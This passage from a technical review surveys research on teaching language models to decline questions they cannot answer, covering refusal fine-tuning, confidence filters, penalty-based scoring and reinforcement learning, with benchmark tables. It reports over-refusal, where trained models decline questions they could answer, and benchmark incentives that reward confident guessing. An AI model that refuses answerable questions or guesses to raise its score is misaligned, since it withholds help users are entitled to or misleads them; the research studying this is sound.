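In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had the model answer each training question once. They kept the correct answer in every example and added "I am sure" if the model had got it right or "I am unsure" if it had not. LLaMA 7B declined 18% of a set of questions with false premises after ordinary fine-tuning and 97% after R-Tuning. The model should have declined every question in that set, so the test could not show whether it had also begun to decline questions it should answer.

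Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) measured both effects in *Alignment for Honesty*. They fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on 8,000 TriviaQA questions, half of which it could already answer. The table shows warranted refusals as a share of the questions that neither the original model nor the fine-tuned one answered correctly, and over-refusals as a share of the questions that the original model answered correctly.

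| Method | Warranted refusals | Over-refusals | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that permits refusal, no training | 33.8% | 12.5% | 64.7% |
| Threshold of 1 in 10 | 47.7% | 9.9% | 71.3% |
| The same, with confidence stated in words | 58.9% | 10.7% | 73.3% |
| All ten attempts used as examples | 67.7% | 15.9% | 68.9% |

The last method keeps each right attempt and replaces each wrong one with a refusal, without applying a threshold. Question B would therefore supply five answers and five refusals. A model trained on these examples should become about as likely to decline a question as it was to fail it. Yang and colleagues tested the model using its most probable response to each question, which probably made the method act like one with a threshold of about one half. That would explain why it produced more refusals of both kinds than the method with a threshold of 1 in 10.

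*Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) counted a question as known only if all ten of the model's answers were right, the strictest threshold. By this standard, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model knew 45% of the TriviaQA test questions. After supervised fine-tuning, it declined 84% of the questions it did not know, but also 43% of those it did know.

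Preference training reduced this over-refusal. Cheng and colleagues taught the model to prefer a correct answer to a refusal on questions it knew, and a refusal to a wrong answer on questions it didn't know. The share of all questions it answered correctly rose from 29% after supervised fine-tuning to 39%, while the share it rightly declined fell from 46% to 39%. The combined share therefore rose from 75% to 78%. A model that declined every question would score 55% on the same measure.

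Cheng and colleagues also trained the Llama model on labels made for a different model, Baichuan 2. It then gave wrong answers to fewer than 2% of the questions, but declined 81% of those it knew. Baichuan's labels contained more refusals, so the result could come from the poor fit, the extra refusals, or both. The earlier experiment by Kang and colleagues, which kept the number of refusals the same, is better evidence that it matters which questions are labeled with refusals.

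Meta used a variant called knowledge probing for its Llama 3 models in 2024. Llama 3 generated factual questions about passages from its own pre-training data, answered each question several times and graded the answers against the passages. If the answers to a question were informative but consistently wrong, it generated a refusal for the training set. This variant needs no ready-made set of questions and answers.

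### Labels that go out of date

The labels describe the model before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning changes what it can do. Suppose training makes question C answerable, perhaps by helping the model recall a fact it had stored. The question's label still trains the model to decline. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) calls this a dynamic conflict and identifies it as a cause of over-refusal. Its method, CRaFT, begins with a preliminary round of training that shows how the model's knowledge is likely to change. The developer then accounts for those changes when preparing the real training data.

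CRaFT also reduces static conflicts, in which questions that the model represents similarly have opposite labels. For example, if the threshold is 6 correct answers in 10 attempts, a question the model gets right 6 times is labeled for an answer, while a very similar one it gets right 5 times is labeled for a refusal. CRaFT takes into account how certain the model is of its responses as well as whether they are correct.

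Labels can also go out of date during later training. If a developer collects them and then trains the model to answer more accurately, it will learn to answer some of the questions labeled for refusal. If the model forgets facts, some questions will still be labeled as answerable when it can no longer get them right. A developer can avoid much of this by collecting labels late in training, or by using reinforcement learning, which scores the model's current attempts.

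### Leaving out borderline questions

Another way to deal with conflicting labels is to drop the questions that cause them. Using probes, An and colleagues had found that known and unknown questions were heavily mixed near the dividing line. They fine-tuned models only on the quarter of questions farthest from it. In the example, this would keep A and C and drop B. They scored each model from 0 to 100 by combining its precision and recall in answering known questions and in declining unknown ones. These are the results for Qwen3-8B trained on TriviaQA.

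| Training questions | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 75.0 | 58.7 |
| Nearest quarter | 73.2 | 58.0 |
| Middle quarter | 74.6 | 58.4 |
| Farthest quarter | 77.6 | 61.6 |
| Answered right in all ten attempts or in none | 76.2 | 60.0 |

The improvement was modest, and a filter that needs no probe achieved nearly half of it. When An and colleagues kept only the farthest sixteenth of the questions, the TriviaQA score fell to 68.1, which they attribute to having too little training data.

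Cleaner labels did not remove the trade-off between errors and refusals. In another experiment, An and colleagues kept the training set at 20,000 questions and varied the share labeled with answers instead of refusals. As that share grew, the models gave more right answers and more wrong ones. The mix of labels therefore affects how cautious a model is, even when each label is reasonable.

### Training without correct answers

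The standard procedure needs an answer key, which may not exist for a specialist subject. Zhang, Diao and colleagues also tested a version that marked questions as "unsure" when the model's ten answers disagreed most, and it generally worked better than checking a single answer against the key. But their training examples still contained the correct answers, so this version needed a key too.

Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, removed correct answers from the process altogether. The model answers each question once, and its confidence is the average log-probability of the answer's m tokens:

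s = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₘ) / m

A two-token answer with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.95 would score −0.05, while one with 0.9 and 0.4 would score −0.51. The questions whose answers score lowest get the reply "I'm not sure." and the rest keep the model's own answer, right or wrong.

Asaria and colleagues compared this with labels based on correctness, using 700 test questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects. They adjusted the confidence cut-off so that both methods answered about the same share of questions. The middle columns show the percentage of a model's answers that were wrong.

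| Model | Before training | Labels from correct answers | Labels from confidence | Questions answered, confidence labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71% | 40% | 39% | 19% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59% | 21% | 17% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45% | 15% | 16% | 38% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 76% | 32% | 29% | 8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 66% | 22% | 19% | 9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 58% | 21% | 18% | 19% |

The differences between the two methods were too small for the test to detect. This does not prove they are equally good, and each result comes from a single training run. But if a model's confidence can replace the answer key this well, the key may mostly help the model act on uncertainty it already has.

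Both methods led models to decline very often. Before training, Qwen3 4B answered about a third of the questions correctly, assuming it attempted nearly all of them. After training on its own confidence, it attempted only 9% of the questions and answered about 7% of the full set correctly. It made far fewer errors, but it declined most of the questions it could have answered correctly.

To check whether more training on the low-confidence questions would have worked as well, Asaria and colleagues gave those questions more weight but kept the model's answers to them. The share of wrong answers stayed about the same, and focusing on difficult questions helped only when the example answers admitted doubt.

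### Leaving the decision to an outside filter

If a model already has a useful signal of which answers are doubtful, a separate filter could read that signal and withhold them. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with abstention training. They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions. For each of the nine combinations, they set the filter's cut-off so that it let through as many answers as the trained model gave.

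R-Tuned models answered between 15% and 74% of the questions. The table shows the average percentage of wrong answers at those rates.

| Method | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% |
| Original model, filtered by a probe | 24.8% |
| Original model, filtered by semantic entropy | 23.6% |
| Model trained for accuracy, filtered by semantic entropy | 22.8% |
| Model trained for accuracy, filtered by a probe | 20.9% |

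In all nine combinations, R-Tuning did worse than the original model with a semantic-entropy filter, which checks how much the model's sampled answers agree.

To explain such differences, Zhang, Wang and colleagues separate two ways of reducing errors. A method can turn wrong answers into right ones, or it can withhold wrong answers. If c is the share of questions answered and r₀ the original error rate, the share of answers that are wrong is

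r = r₀/c − G₁ − ((1 − c)/c) × G₂

G₁ is the number of wrong answers corrected minus the number of right answers made wrong, divided by the number of questions answered. G₂ is the share of declined questions that the original model got wrong.

A model that gets 40 of 100 questions wrong might be trained to decline 50 of them, including 33 it used to get wrong. On the 50 it still answers, it corrects four of its seven old errors and makes one new one. Then r₀/c is 0.80, G₁ is 0.06 and G₂ is 0.66, so the share of its answers that are wrong is 0.80 − 0.06 − 0.66 = 0.08, or 8%. A filter that declined the same 50 questions but left the other answers unchanged would leave 14% wrong.

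A model trained with reinforcement learning did better than the original model with a semantic-entropy filter, but almost entirely because it gave better answers. On average, the original model had wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions the trained model declined and 84.6% of those the filter declined. A lower error rate after abstention training is therefore weak evidence that a model has become better at recognizing what it doesn't know.

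A filter also lets the developer change the cut-off without retraining, so the same model could use a strict cut-off for a pharmacist and a looser one for a pub quiz. But most of the questions in each of the three sets have answers. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, semantic entropy was barely better than chance at spotting unanswerable questions, so a filter that works for trivia might miss them.

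### Selecting examples or rewriting them

Curation usually means choosing which examples to keep, whereas the methods above change the answers in the examples. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest comparison of the two approaches so far, testing both on the same examples.

They used 64,000 examples from Tülu 3, a public collection of fine-tuning data, and four base models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each model, they looked for the examples with the greatest effect on abstention. Training a model again without each example in turn would have been far too expensive, so they estimated the effects with influence functions. For a training example z, the formula is

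influence(z) = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here f measures the probability the model assigns to suitable refusals to 300 questions, most of them unanswerable or based on a false premise. L(z) is the model's loss on the example, and ∇ indicates how a quantity changes with the weights. H describes the curvature of the overall training loss, which determines how far the weights would shift if the example counted for slightly more. A positive result means refusals are predicted to become more likely if the example counts for more.

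Luo and colleagues took the 1,600 examples with the highest scores and the 1,600 with the lowest, each group making up 2.5% of the data. One low-scoring example asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know?" The original answer compares them confidently. The researchers then trained each base model again after making one change to one group:

- They deleted the examples.
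- They doubled the weight of the examples.
- They replaced the answers with refusals, drawn from 80 different wordings.
- They replaced the answers with statements of willingness, such as "Absolutely, I am fully ready to comply with your request."

They kept the questions, the order of the data and the training settings the same, and applied the same changes to randomly chosen examples for comparison.

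Deleting training examples or giving them extra weight had weak and inconsistent effects. Deleting the examples that supposedly discouraged abstention did not reliably increase it, and some changes had the opposite of the predicted effect. Changing the weights by other amounts or selecting 800 or 3,200 examples instead of 1,600 did not produce a consistent pattern either.

Rewriting examples as refusals made the models abstain more, and rewriting them as statements of willingness made them abstain less. Rewriting more examples generally had a larger effect. The next table shows how often each model abstained when a question required it, using a selection of questions from AbstentionBench.

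| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten as refusals | Highest-scoring examples rewritten | Lowest-scoring examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

The choice of examples therefore mattered, but mainly when the researchers also changed the answers. Influence scores were also better than several simpler methods for picking which examples to rewrite. One of those methods picked the examples whose hidden states most resembled those for unanswerable questions, but many of these examples already had suitable refusals, so rewriting them added little.

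Selecting data can't supply an answer that the data lacks. Deleting the confident comparison of the two pieces of music removes one bad example from a large collection, but doesn't show the model what to say instead. Selection can still affect whether a model declines to answer if the collection already contains suitable refusals, as when An and colleagues varied the proportion of refusals in their training set. Ordinary fine-tuning data may contain few such refusals.

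The study covers only small changes to one fine-tuning collection, so it doesn't show that deletion never works. A developer who removed every confident answer to an unanswerable question might get a different result. The study also provides little evidence about filtering pre-training text, where selection affects which facts a model learns.

Rewriting did not clearly improve the models' judgement either. The share of all test questions on which they correctly chose to answer or abstain stayed within 1.5 percentage points of its original value. The models abstained more often, but many of the extra refusals were mistakes. For OLMo 2 7B, the published figures imply that refusals of answerable questions rose from about 11% to 24% when the researchers rewrote the lowest-scoring examples. The questions meant to prompt a refusal were ones nobody could properly answer, so the test did not measure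 whether each model recognized the gaps in its own knowledge.

### Refusing what the model knows

To detect over-refusal, a developer can record which questions a model answers correctly before training and count how many of them it declines afterwards. Yang and colleagues did this and found over-refusal rates of 10–16%, while Cheng and colleagues' stricter threshold led to a rate of 43%. A test made up only of unanswerable questions would not detect over-refusal.

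Refusal training also needs to be tested on ordinary requests, because the model trained with Recall Rewrite had learned to decline some requests for jokes. Yang and colleagues tested models on 1,320 requests for things like summaries, code and creative writing. GPT-4 rated the original model's responses 8.62 out of 10 on average, and those of two versions trained to refuse 8.61 and 8.56. Refusal training for factual questions therefore doesn't necessarily make a model less useful for other work.

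### Learning a phrase or a topic

A model can learn the wording of a refusal without declining. One model that Yang and colleagues trained apologized that it could not answer whether Thomas Edison feared the dark, then said there was no record of it. Their automatic check looked for phrases such as "I apologize" and "not familiar with", so it could count a response as a refusal even if the response made claims. Cheng and colleagues' check missed refusals when a model reworded its standard phrase, so they had to search for a shorter part of it. A better test is to have a person or another model judge whether the response gives an answer, whatever its wording.

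A model can also learn which topics usually call for a refusal. In most of the datasets that Zhang, Diao and colleagues used, GPT-3.5 gave more varied answers to the questions marked "unsure" than to the rest, even though the labels came from other models. The marked questions were evidently harder in general, so a model could learn to say "unsure" to any question that looks difficult.

Researchers could detect such a shortcut by pairing questions of the same form, topic and obscurity, where the model can answer only one question in each pair. A model that relies on the topic would answer both or decline both. Researchers could also train two models with different knowledge on each other's labels, keeping the number of refusals equal. If each model did just as well with the other's labels as with its own, it would probably be learning about the questions rather than about its own knowledge.

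### New subjects and formats

Zhang, Diao and colleagues call refusal a "meta-skill" that carries over to new tasks, but the evidence is mixed. They scored each model from 0 to 100 on how well its confidence ranked its right answers above its wrong ones. On unfamiliar subjects in one set of factual questions, R-Tuning raised LLaMA 13B's score from 64 to 77 but lowered LLaMA 7B's from 78 to 75, both compared with ordinary fine-tuning. *Rejection Improves Reliability* (2024) reports that supervised fine-tuning for honesty often generalizes poorly.

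The change of format was a bigger obstacle for Yang and colleagues. After training on TriviaQA, their model that used all ten attempts declined 86% of 1,000 questions about who wrote papers published after its training data ended. But on the multiple-choice test MMLU, it declined only 9.5% of the questions it should have declined. Adding 284 multiple-choice examples to the training data raised this to 79%, but the model then also declined 45% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. A small amount of data can therefore get a model to refuse questions in a new format without teaching it to reliably tell which ones to refuse.

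How well a model learns to decline also depends on the kind of unanswerable question. In the study by Luo and colleagues, rewriting the most influential examples worked best on the two kinds of question used to select those examples. On questions that lacked necessary context, it often helped less than rewriting random examples. These results suggest that the models had not simply learned to refuse everything, and that learning to notice a false premise does not teach a model to notice missing information. Testing for transfer therefore requires holding out whole subjects, formats and reasons for refusal, because testing only on new questions of a familiar kind will overstate the model's ability.

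### Confidently wrong facts

A model that has learned a falsehood may repeat it in every attempt, unlike one that is guessing. Before training, Yang and colleagues' model named three different wrong conductors in three attempts at one question, so it was evidently guessing.

The standard procedure labels both cases as refusals. When the model is consistently wrong, this trains it to decline a question it seems sure about. Such training may leave the error in place or make the model withhold correct answers that it would give with equal confidence.

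Labels based on confidence have the opposite weakness, because they train the model to repeat falsehoods it is confident about. Asaria and colleagues call this the method's main limitation. In one analysis, 36% of all questions received wrong answers that were too confident for the method to flag. That analysis must have used a much looser cut-off than their main comparison, where no model gave wrong answers to more than about 7% of the questions. A stricter cut-off catches more of these errors but also withholds more right answers.

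Average error rates count confident errors and ordinary guesses together. To separate them, a developer can collect questions to which the model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer, then measure how often it declines them after training. The test should also include questions that the model answers correctly just as consistently. If it declines both kinds equally often, it has become more cautious without learning which of its beliefs are false. Correcting those beliefs requires accurate information from outside the model, which cleaner training text could provide but refusal training cannot.

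## How scoring and rewards decide whether a model guesses

The last premise of the case for "yes" was that a model's internal distinction between what it does and doesn't know determines what it says. Supervised refusal training can strengthen that connection, but the scores and rewards that developers use also affect it, and many of them favour guessing. A model trained with those may answer a question even when it has a reliable internal signal that it doesn't know the answer.

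### When guessing pays

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability p of being right, it scores p on average by answering and 0 by declining. Guessing therefore raises the expected score whenever p is above zero, even when the model is guessing a birthday with a one-in-365 chance of being right.

Kalai and colleagues made this argument in the paper that OpenAI released in September 2025, alongside their statistical bound on hallucination. They imagine a Model A that always admits uncertainty when it should, and a similar Model B that guesses instead. Model B scores higher on such tests. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, has a model rate each response on a scale, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score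 lower than a fair answer with made-up claims.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. To encourage a model to answer only when its confidence is above some threshold t, a test can subtract t / (1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of 1 point, and a threshold of 0.75 means a penalty of 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for the second case, but its formula gives 3.) The table shows the average score for answering, compared with 0 for declining.

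| Chance of being right | No penalty | t = 0.5, penalty 1 | t = 0.75, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

A model that is 60% sure should answer under the smaller penalty and decline under the larger one. Some exams for people have also penalized wrong answers. The SAT, an American college admissions test, used to subtract a quarter of a point for each wrong answer to a question with five options. This corresponds to a threshold of 0.2, so a blind guess neither gained nor lost points on average.

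### Stating the penalty in the question

OpenAI's paper proposes that test makers state the confidence threshold and the penalty in each question. For example, a question might end with an instruction to answer only if the model is more than 75% confident, because a mistake loses 3 points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0.

Kalai and colleagues want this in the main tests that developers compete on, such as SWE-bench, which tests models on repairing software. A separate hallucination test would add only one score that favours declining to answer, while many others would still favour guessing. They also want the question to state the threshold, so that one model could do well at every penalty by adjusting its caution. If the penalty is hidden, a model has no basis for that adjustment, and no single model will be best at every penalty unless it is always right.

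They call this ability behavioural calibration. A tester can check for it by asking the same questions at several thresholds and comparing the numbers of right and wrong answers. The model doesn't have to state a percentage, which avoids replies like the paper's example, "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th."

The paper concedes some of the objections. The ideal penalty would reflect the harm a mistake does, which depends on the user and the purpose, so any threshold in a general test is somewhat arbitrary. Sorting responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" is also crude. Under the simplest version of the rule, a biography with one wrong date is scored the same as one with twenty.

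A model may also fail to act on the threshold. Terven and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B trivia questions with thresholds of 65% and 85% in the prompt. Without further training, it answered 79% of the questions, and 43% of those answers were wrong. If it had followed even the lower threshold and judged its confidence correctly, less than 35% of its answers would have been wrong.

Most users don't state a threshold either. A model could learn to be careful when a question mentions penalties but keep guessing in ordinary conversation. To rule this out, a test would also have to include questions without the extra instruction.

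The broader claim that tests cause models to guess is plausible but hard for outsiders to verify. The paper proves which response earns the most points and shows that most popular tests reward guessing. It doesn't measure how much of any model's guessing comes from developers' efforts to raise those scores. Reinforcement learning provides more direct evidence, because there the score is the training signal.

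### Reasoning training weakens abstention

Much recent reinforcement learning teaches models to reason at length before they answer. It uses problems whose answers a program can check, and usually rewards correct answers. In a December 2025 talk about the OpenAI paper, its co-author Santosh Vempala argued that training after pre-training makes hallucination worse by penalizing "I don't know" as much as an error.

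*AbstentionBench* tested whether reasoning training makes models less willing to abstain. Its developers, at Meta, reviewed 82 existing datasets and combined the suitable ones with some of their own, for a total of 20 datasets and more than 35,000 questions. The questions call for abstention on six grounds:

- Nobody knows the answer.
- The question assumes something false.
- The answer may have changed since the model's training.
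- The answer depends on personal opinion.
- The question leaves out a necessary fact, such as a dog's weight when the user asks how much of a drug to give it.
- It is unclear what the user wants.

To create more questions with missing facts, the researchers took mathematics and science problems and deleted everything before the final question. For instance, a problem about a baker who has 24 rolls and sells 9 would become "How many are left?" Another model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each response was an abstention. Its judgments matched human labels on about 88% of a sample.

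The main comparison used two pairs of models, each consisting of an ordinary chat model and a reasoning model fine-tuned from it, so both models in a pair had the same pre-training. When they should have abstained, the reasoning models did so 24% less often, on average, than the chat models. Abstention also fell in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training emphasizes. The models often invented the missing facts and then solved the resulting problem.

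Longer reasoning did not reliably improve abstention. The researchers limited one of the models, s1.1, to between 512 and 4,096 tokens of reasoning. With a longer limit it solved more problems, but its abstention stayed the same on one set of questions and got worse on another. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results when they varied its reasoning effort.

Both reasoning models in these pairs learned mainly by imitating reasoning that other models had written, so any effect of a reward for correctness would have come indirectly, through those other models. A more direct test used Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training generally increased appropriate abstention, except on questions that left out a necessary fact. The last stage, reinforcement learning with checkable answers, reduced appropriate abstention. The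 researchers suspect that the clear-cut reward was responsible, but they did not train a version with a different reward to check.

The models' written reasoning often expressed doubt before they gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally recognize when a problem has no solution but fail to say so. Both findings count against the fourth premise, because the information was present but the final answer did not reflect it. However, treating every expression of doubt as a refusal would not work, because when *AbstentionBench* counted doubts in the reasoning as abstentions, more of the abstentions were unwarranted. This was especially true for s1.1, whose training encourages it to question its own work.

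A system prompt, which gives a model general instructions before the conversation starts, helped more. With a prompt that described when to abstain, both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often when they should, without many more needless refusals. The models could therefore recognize more cases that called for abstaining than they normally acted on, though the researchers doubt that a prompt fixes the underlying problem.

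Reasoning doesn't always make a model guess more. Both o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini reason before answering, but only gpt-5-thinking-mini often declined to answer questions on SimpleQA. OpenAI also reported in 2025 that GPT-5 hallucinated significantly less than earlier models, especially when reasoning. These results show only that a model can reason and still abstain often, because OpenAI has not described the rewards in enough detail to tell whether they explain the difference.

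### Rewards that give credit for doubt

When a reward for correctness encourages guessing, developers can change it. TruthRL, a 2025 method, gives different rewards for correct answers, abstentions and errors. If these are 1, 0 and −1, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the model is more than 50% sure. With fixed rewards like these, the model learns to apply the same confidence threshold to every question.

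*Beyond Binary Rewards*, by Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), instead rewards a model for stating its confidence accurately. In this method, called RLCR, the model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and receives

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right. If it states 60%, it earns 0.84 when right and −0.36 when wrong, or 0.36 on average. If it states 95%, it earns almost 1 when right but loses about 0.9 when wrong, for an average of only 0.24. The best policy is to state the true probability, and a reward or score with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

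A model that states its true probability p of being correct earns p² on average, which is never below zero. The reward therefore favours honest percentages but gives the model no reason to withhold an answer.

Terven and colleagues used a reward that depends on a threshold τ (the Greek letter tau) stated in the prompt:

- A correct answer earns 1 − τ.
- A wrong answer earns −τ.
- "IDK" earns 0.

At a threshold of 0.85, for example, a correct answer scores 0.15 and a mistake scores −0.85. Dividing all three rewards by 1 − τ turns them into 1, −τ / (1 − τ) and 0, which is the rule Kalai and colleagues proposed. Before this division, the expected reward for answering is p − τ, so answering is again better than abstaining only when p is above the threshold.

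During training, the model writes several responses to the same question. Training then makes each response more likely if its reward is higher than the average reward for the others, and less likely if it is lower. Here is an invented group of four responses at a threshold of 0.75.

| Response | Ordinary reward | Difference from the others | Threshold reward | Difference from the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
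| Correct | 1 | +1.00 | 0.25 | +0.75 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.33 | −0.75 | −0.58 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.33 | −0.75 | −0.58 |
| IDK | 0 | −0.33 | 0 | +0.42 |

The ordinary reward makes "IDK" less likely, just as it does the wrong answers. The threshold reward makes it more likely.

But suppose the fourth response had been another wrong answer. Under both rewards, the differences would then be +1.00 for the correct response and −0.33 for each wrong one. The threshold subtracts the same amount from every answer, so it cancels out when training compares them. A model that never says "IDK" therefore learns nothing from the penalty, however large it is. This is a good reason to start with some supervised refusal training, so that the model declines often enough for the reward to have an effect. Terven and colleagues didn't do this in their main experiment, though Qwen3-14B already declined some questions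 when the prompt allowed it.

### A trained model against a trained filter

Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on 504 trivia questions at thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90%, then tested it at 65% and 85%. They tried four versions of the training, each with three random seeds. Three matched the penalty to the threshold in the prompt, while the fourth always used the penalty for the 75% threshold.

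They compared these with two filters that left the original model unchanged. The simpler one used the model's P(True) score, rescaled on a separate set of 500 questions. For the other, a learned selector, they marked four of Qwen's answers to each of 2,000 questions and trained a separate copy of the model to predict which were right. Both filters showed an answer only if its estimated chance of being right was above the threshold.

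The table gives averages over the two test thresholds. The score is the average reward, so always declining would score 0 and answering everything correctly would score 0.25. NQ is Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

| Method | Trivia answered | Trivia answers wrong | Trivia score | NQ answered | NQ answers wrong | NQ score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, threshold in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
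| Reinforcement learning, fixed penalty | 46.3% | 31.0% | −0.027 | 23.4% | 58.5% | −0.077 |
| Reinforcement learning, best version | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
| Filter using P(True) | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |

Reinforcement learning made the model much more careful than the prompt alone did, but its best version did no better on trivia than the simple filter. The selector did best. It let through more answers than the simple filter, with fewer errors among them. It had learned something new about which answers were right, since the area under the ROC curve rose from 0.779 to 0.852. Training all three selectors took less than two hours, compared with nearly 24 for the twelve reinforcement learning runs.

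None of these methods worked on NQ. All the scores were negative, so under the study's scoring rule a user would have been better off with no answers. The filters had learned their rescaling from trivia questions, and it did not carry over to a different kind of question.

The stated threshold also had little effect on how often the trained model answered. When the threshold rose from 65% to 85%, the share of trivia questions that the best version answered fell by only 2 percentage points. The share fell by about the same amount in the version with a fixed penalty, whose reward had never depended on the threshold. The trained model was therefore generally cautious rather than behaviourally calibrated. The selector, which applies the threshold directly, went from answering about 41% of the questions to 21%.

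Automatic marking may have made the training less effective. The team counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched one of the accepted wordings. A person reviewed 150 responses with help from ChatGPT and found 40 correct answers that the program had marked wrong. The team had not chosen the 150 at random, so this isn't an estimate of the overall error rate. But penalizing correct answers for their wording could teach a model to decline questions it can answer. Correcting the reviewed cases did not change the main result on trivia.

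The experiment was small, and Terven and colleagues don't conclude that reinforcement learning can't teach abstention. The results varied widely between seeds. For instance, matching the penalty to the threshold beat the fixed penalty in two runs and lost in the third. TruthRL used different data and had a model judge the answers, so its results may not be comparable. Still, the selector's advantage agrees with earlier experiments by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in which filters did better than a model trained to abstain.

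An earlier phase of the project tested the choice of reward more directly. The team trained three models separately with the ordinary reward for correctness and with the threshold reward, then scored all of them by the threshold rule. Scores were 0.13 to 0.45 higher with the threshold reward than with the ordinary one in all six combinations of model and question set. On trivia, Qwen3-14B scored 0.03 with the threshold reward and −0.13 with the ordinary one. A model should do better on the rule it trained on, but the size of the difference shows how strongly the reward can affect guessing. Even with the threshold reward, models scored below zero in five of the six combinations.

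### Accuracy and guessing in late 2026

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, penalizes wrong answers. Its main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so answering raises a model's expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be correct. Jackson and colleagues published the original version in November 2025, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law and health to software engineering.

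Soon after the benchmark's launch, only four of 40 models had scores above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led with a score of 13. Its lead came mostly from greater knowledge, as its accuracy was 14 percentage points higher than the previous leader's.

Artificial Analysis introduced version 1.1 of the test in October 2026, with 3,000 questions according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. It had removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Even so, Artificial Analysis' page for the test listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first at the start of November with a score of 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

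Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy but not the highest score, and the company's published figures show why. Fable scored 46 with 68% correct, so it answered about 22% of questions wrongly. Carbon's score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly. The table shows how the two would compare under different penalties. The calculated figures are approximate because the published ones are whole numbers.

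| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 68% | 58.6% |
| Wrong | 22% | 4.6% |
| Declined or partly correct | 10% | 36.8% |
| Hallucination rate | 69% | 11% |
| Score with no penalty | 68 | 59 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 (t = 0.5) | 46 | 54 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 (t = 0.75) | 2 | 45 |
| Score with a penalty of 9 (t = 0.9) | −130 | 17 |

Fable scores higher than Carbon only if a wrong answer loses less than about half a point, a threshold of around 35%. Fable might suit someone who checks every answer and wants as many leads as possible. Carbon is much safer for someone who relies on the answers, although it gives fewer correct ones, either because it learned less or because it declines some questions it could answer. The questions didn't mention these larger penalties, and Fable might have declined more often if they had.

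The models that knew the most were different from those that guessed the least. Anthropic's models had the three highest accuracies, while Gemini 4 Argon (4%), Gemini 4 Carbon and Command A+ had the three lowest hallucination rates. Argon was not among the top three on the main score, which implies that it answered fewer than half the questions correctly.

The pattern was similar on the older questions in April 2026, when Artificial Analysis listed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, at 57%, and xAI's Grok 4.20 as the one with the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%. No model was in the top three for both. So the most knowledgeable model isn't always the best at admitting what it doesn't know. These lists cover only the leaders, so they don't show how accuracy and guessing are related across all models.

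Part of the difference comes from the measure. The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model failed to answer correctly, and these differ from model to model. Suppose two models each give 20 wrong answers to 100 questions, but one gets 40 right and the other 70. Their hallucination rates are 20/60, or 33%, and 20/30, or 67%. The second model is more useful, yet its rate is twice as high. This doesn't explain the gap between Fable and Carbon, because Fable also gave over four times as many wrong answers.

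The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general ranking that combines nine tests, now gives some credit for abstention, as Kalai and colleagues wanted. Accuracy on one of the tests, AA-Omniscience, makes up 10% of the index. Another 5% depends on how often a model that doesn't answer correctly avoids giving a wrong answer, for example by abstaining. A model with Carbon's results would gain from answering another question, instead of abstaining, only if its chance of being right were above about 58%. But this threshold depends on the model's other answers, and it isn't included in any of the questions. Most of the other tests in the index still give points only for success.

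### Data or rewards

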